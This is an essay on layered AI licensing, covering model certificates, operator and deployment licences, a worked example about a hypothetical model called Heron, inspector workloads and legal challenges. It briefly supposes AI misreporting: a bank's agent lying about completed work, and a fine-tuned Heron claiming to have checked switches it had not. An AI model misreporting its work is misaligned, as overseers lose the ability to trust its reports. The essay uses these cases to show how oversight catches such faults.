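A finality rule for AI would stop a bank's supervisor from demanding a new test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. A supervisor who doubted the original finding would ask the model regulator to reopen it for everyone.

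The AI rule should be easier to reopen than the nuclear one, though. A company that has started building a certified reactor could lose billions if the NRC changes its mind, whereas a developer can replace a hosted model in a day. AI certificates can also be much shorter. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) extends the nuclear term from 15 years to 40 because 15 years had not given companies enough time to gain operating experience before renewal. A popular AI model can gain more users in a week than an examiner could study in a lifetime, so operating experience would accumulate much sooner.

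The nuclear precedent has had little practical use. Five design certifications were in effect in 2025, and two others had expired because nobody applied in time to renew them. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* counts only two reactors that began operating under the old licensing process in nearly 40 years. Finality saves effort when many users share a design, which is much more common with AI models than with reactors.

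### Which layer should check which danger?

A combined scheme could assess each hazard at the layer closest to actual use that can both observe and control it. The layers, starting with the closest, are the deployment, the company that hosts the model, and the model itself.

| Hazard | Who can observe and control it? | Where to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help make weapons | The developer, with specialist testers | Model certificate |
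| Theft of the weights | The company that stores them | Operator licence |
| Biased hiring | The employer, if it has enough applicants | Deployment licence |
| An agent's permissions | The organisation that sets them | Deployment licence |
| Misuse across many accounts | The host | Operator licence |

A hospital that uses an AI model to advise on doses will never find out whether the model could help make a nerve agent, because no doctor will ask it. The model's type certificate therefore has to cover that hazard. The hospital can see exactly which patient records an AI agent can open, and can revoke that access, so the agent's permissions remain part of the deployment approval.

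Biased hiring is less simple because an employer knows who applied and who was shortlisted, but a small employer may have too few applicants to notice a problem. Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An employer would need about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test. A supermarket chain could get that many in a month, but a firm that hires three people a year would never get enough, so its vendor should pool results from many customers and check them for bias.

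With mass misuse, each user may look harmless. A fraudster could open 500 accounts and send a few deceptive messages from each, and only the host, besides the fraudster, could see that all 500 followed the same script. Because the fraudster can also observe and control the fraud, the rule must exclude anyone who wants the harm to happen. Downloaded weights have no host, so the model certificate must cover the hazard instead.

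Sometimes a hazard is visible at one layer but controlled at another. A bank may notice that its agent lies about what work it has completed, but only the developer can retrain the model. The bank's licence should then require it to limit the damage and report the problem, and the developer's licence should require the developer to respond.

### One model from training to incident

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron. A bank wants it to pay invoices, and an electricity company wants it to help run a power grid. The companies submit the following evidence:

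| Step | Who submits what | Evidence reused |
|---|---|---|
| Operator licence | Developer: security plan, monitoring records and a list of people who can halt a model | The data centre owner's licence |
| Model certificate | Developer: digital fingerprint of the weights, test results and a safety case for hosted access | Operator licence |
| Class licence | Bank: a one-page notice giving its payment limits and a responsible manager | Model certificate and operator licence |
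| Individual permit | Grid company: Heron's permissions, simulator results, staffing and a backup plan | Model certificate and operator licence, where their conditions match |
| Fine-tune | Developer: quick tests of the tuned version. Grid company: new simulator results | Tests of what fine-tuning can unlock, and the staffing and backup plans |
| Update | Developer: new weights and a comparison with the baseline version | Test designs, human results on the same tasks and the operator licence |
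| Incident | Grid company: a report and logs. Developer: a search for similar cases | Every finding that the incident does not contradict |

The operator licence comes first, because thieves could steal Heron's weights as soon as training produces them. Inspectors time an emergency stop and try to copy a dummy file out of the building. If the developer rents its chips, the data centre's owner needs a licence as well. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply separately to train a model in one of them. The developer's licence covers every model it trains and hosts, so inspectors won't repeat the work for Heron's successor.

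The model regulator then spends 1,000 person-days on Heron, most of them before the developer's staff start using it for ordinary work. When Heron's filters are on and it is limited to 50 million tokens per task, skilled testers cannot get it to give serious help with a pathogen or complete a simulated attack on a power grid. With the filters off, it completes the attack. The regulator therefore certifies Heron for hosted access only, with the filters on and the same token limit. The certificate does not cover medical doses, invoices or the safe running of a grid.

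The bank uses a class licence, so it can file its notice in the morning and start that afternoon. The host's software checks the notice number before it lets Heron make payments. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes machine-readable permissions that would make such checks automatic.

The grid company wants Heron to plan how to reroute electricity after a fault and to operate some switches by itself. This use needs an individual permit, because a mistake could black out a city. The energy regulator accepts the findings on pathogens and weight security, but needs to know where the company's plans differ from the conditions on the certificate.

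A 2026 NRC rule is a useful model. It lets companies reuse evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorised. The applicant must show how the old evidence meets the NRC's requirements and address any change in the reactor's design, function, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

The list of differences for Heron shows that the company planned to allow 200 million tokens per task during storms. That is four times the certified budget, so the finding on cyberattacks would no longer apply. The company could pay for a new assessment, but keeps to the certified budget instead. It also tests Heron on a simulator with 500 past faults. The energy regulator lets Heron operate 30 switches that cannot cut off a hospital, and an engineer must confirm everything else.

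Six months later, the company uses the developer's online service to fine-tune Heron on ten years of fault reports. The tuned version makes better plans, but in a quick test it sometimes reports checking a switch when it has not. The developer goes back to a copy saved earlier in the run, which plans almost as well and passes the test. The model regulator extends the certificate to this version for this customer, and the energy regulator reviews the new simulator results, but neither has to look at the company's staffing again.

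The developer then updates Heron for everyone. The new version scores 8% above the baseline on hacking tests, which is enough to trigger a full assessment. Nobody knows which earlier results still hold after the retraining, so the regulator runs all its main tests again. The assessment takes 200 person-days instead of 1,000, because the regulator can reuse its test designs and its timings of human experts, which took longer to produce than the tests took to run.

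The updated version passes, and the bank can switch to it without filing anything, because the class licence accepts any certified version. The grid company keeps its old version for up to 90 days while it repeats the fine-tuning on the new weights and reruns the 500 faults.

During a winter storm, Heron proposes switching on a line where a repair crew is working. The crew had given notice that the line would be free by noon, and Heron missed a later message cancelling that notice. An engineer rejects the plan. The company reports the near miss within 24 hours to both regulators and the developer, and withdraws Heron's control of the 30 switches.

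The developer searches its records, asks other customers, and learns that the bank's agent has paid three invoices that suppliers had withdrawn. The bank had treated these payments as clerical errors, and the developer might not have connected them without the grid company's report. The updated version tends to overlook cancellations late in long documents, so the model regulator suspends it for everyone, and customers return to the previous version. If the grid company's own software had failed to pass on the message, only the company's permit would have needed attention.

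### How many inspectors?

Suppose a country has 10 frontier models and 100,000 deployments. Certifying a model takes 1,000 person-days, as with Heron, and reviewing a deployment takes five.

| Scheme | Work on models | Work on deployments | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every deployment | None | 100,000 × 5 = 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Certify models only | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
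| Certify models and review 2% of deployments | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 | 20,000 |

If an inspector works 220 days a year, the first scheme needs about 2,270 inspectors and the combined one about 90. The larger staff might still miss Heron's ability to attack a power grid, because a five-day inspection at a bank would not reveal it.

The invented figures understate the combined scheme's review time in two ways. First, the riskiest deployments would probably take longer than average to review. At 50 days each, the 2,000 reviews would take 100,000 days and the total would rise to 110,000, still less than a quarter of the first scheme's. Second, updates also take time to review. If each model had 5.8 full reviews a year, as in the earlier example of 50 updates, and each review took 200 days, they would add 11,600 days. Updates would also add review time to a scheme that reviews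 every deployment, since one update could reopen thousands of reviews at once.

Misclassification is a bigger worry than staffing. The other 98,000 deployments would operate under class licences or with no licence at all. If 1% of them belonged in the high-risk group, 980 high-risk deployments would get no individual review. Inspectors who checked 1,000 at random would find about ten. That is enough to estimate the size of the problem, but the regulator would need tips, incident reports and the hosts' records to find most of the others.

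### Would approval only cause delay?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues against any requirement for government permission before release. He writes that developers often produce new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He thinks the deeper cause of cyber risk is the insecure and outdated software that critical systems already run on, and that governments should fix this software instead of holding back the models.

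The comparison with aircraft exaggerates the likely delay. Certifying a model against only a few extreme dangers would take much less work, and in the summer of 2026 GPT-5.6 went on general release 13 days after its limited preview. But even a short delay matters when AI is improving quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by nearly half during a two-month review (2^(2/3.6) ≈ 1.47). Developers could avoid some of the delay by letting examiners test the model while their own staff are trying it.

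A review does not fix software, as Castro says, but it can give defenders time to find and fix flaws if they get access to the model during the review, before attackers do. His remedy works less well against biological weapons, since nobody can patch the human body against an unknown pathogen.

A legal deadline would help, but the law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval could allow a dangerous model to be released because of a backlog, while automatic refusal could allow officials to block a model without giving a reason. One solution is to require a regulator that needs more time to ask a court for it and explain why.

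### Secret and partisan decisions

Castro also fears that technical decisions would become political and that developers would compete for officials' favour. The Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation than he does, has a similar fear about the release reviews of 2026. It imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, giving it early access to the best models while refusing the Democrats the same access. A president could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

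A combined scheme can remove some of these opportunities. The agency that certifies a model should have no power to choose the model's customers. A class licence with published conditions would give both parties' committees access on the same terms. The think tank suggests disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to override the executive's restrictions.

A developer cannot challenge a classified test result it is not allowed to see, so the law might let security-cleared lawyers and independent testers examine the evidence on its behalf. Splitting the work between an AI agency and existing supervisors would make it harder for one official to control the whole scheme. This would help less in a country where the president appoints the heads of most of these bodies.

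### Could American courts strike it down?

Castro compares AI models to software, publishing and speech, for which American law has long rejected requiring government permission in advance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing law could still survive a legal challenge if Congress wrote it carefully.

They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not the weights. The Supreme Court has never ruled on these points. If the amendment does apply, judges would probably treat a licence as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get an official's permission before speaking. Such a law needs four safeguards:

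- Clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- Prompt decisions
- Review by a court
- A burden on the government to justify a refusal

The fourth safeguard conflicts with safety cases, in which the developer must prove that its model is safe enough. A law could require the developer to submit the evidence and still make the government defend any refusal in court. That might work when testers have watched a model complete an attack. A refusal would be much harder to defend if the regulator's only reason was that nobody understood the model well enough.

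The safeguards are unnecessary if the law regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, whatever its content. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns content, so judges might apply "strict scrutiny", which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even through training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States.

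This is another reason to keep the model certificate narrow. A certificate covering a model's political bias or general truthfulness would be much harder to defend than one covering pathogens. Permits for agents that move money or operate switches should be even easier to defend, because they mainly regulate conduct.

Congress would also have to authorize the scheme clearly. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a matter. They also warn that agencies make rules too slowly for AI, so Congress would need to let the regulator revise its technical tests faster than ordinary procedure allows.

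### Large firms, blame and foreign models

Smith warns that complicated licensing rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. If an application cost $5 million, for example, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. *Certified Safe* lists filtering out safe models before the full process begins and keeping the regulatory burden low among its main challenges. A cheap screening test could let clearly weak models skip the full process. Start-ups that build on a certified model would also avoid the application cost, but they would depend more on the large developers whose models had certificates.

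Several layers of approval may also make it easier for each company to blame another. Aviation law reduces this risk by assigning each duty to a specific party. According to the National Research Council, the manufacturer is responsible for an aircraft's original airworthiness and the operator for keeping it airworthy, even if the aircraft is leased or a contractor does the maintenance. A bank could likewise remain responsible for its AI agent's payments even if it rented the agent from a start-up.

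The regulator is unlikely to have to compensate victims if its review was careless. In 1984 the Supreme Court barred negligence claims against the FAA over its certification of aircraft, and held that the duty to meet the safety rules "lies with the manufacturer and operator". If an AI certificate also shielded the developer from lawsuits, victims might have nobody to sue. The law should therefore specify that a certificate is not a complete defence.

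Castro's objection about foreign models is harder to answer. Other countries will keep producing powerful models, and anyone can download those with open weights. Determined criminals could use them while American companies waited for permission.

Deployment rules would still apply to legitimate users, wherever the model came from. A grid company that wanted to use an uncertified foreign model would have to get it assessed first, much as an importer may have to for a foreign car. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting foreign developers buy the latest AI chips only if they join a regulatory scheme. This gives a government influence over them while the best chips are scarce and it controls their supply. It would not affect a country that makes its own chips, or a criminal with a model that is already online. The main protection against that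 criminal is better security, as Castro recommends.

### Disclosure, audit and liability instead

A government could do without prior approval. Developers would publish their test results, outside auditors would check them, and courts would make companies pay for harm. Castro favours a version of this, with targeted safeguards, liability, and more money for CAISI's testing.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds independent certification, which doesn't require a government licence. The law would set minimum requirements, technical standards would turn them into detailed specifications, and independent certifiers would check companies against the standards. Developers already produce much of the necessary evidence, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Certifiers could start work before a legislature passes a law. However, the paper says certificates may change little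 if buyers don't care about them. Governments could make certificates matter more by refusing to buy uncertified systems, and insurers could do so by charging more to cover them.

For most uses, this alternative is probably better than a licence. If an assistant writes a bad letter, somebody can correct it, and a company that overpays an invoice can usually recover the money. The combined scheme already treats most deployments in much the same way, through class licences.

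Liability works badly when the harm is greater than the responsible company can pay for. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would have little financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though that would be worth 20 times as much to the public. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer is likely to cover the full $1 trillion. *AI Deployment Authorisation* also argues that insurers cannot price the risk properly until someone has assessed each deployment.

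A different weakness of disclosure and audits is that an auditor may find a serious danger but have no power to stop the release. A law could give a regulator emergency powers for that situation. The regulator could act on a hosted model even after launch, if someone noticed the danger in time, but with open weights it would have to act before the developer published them.
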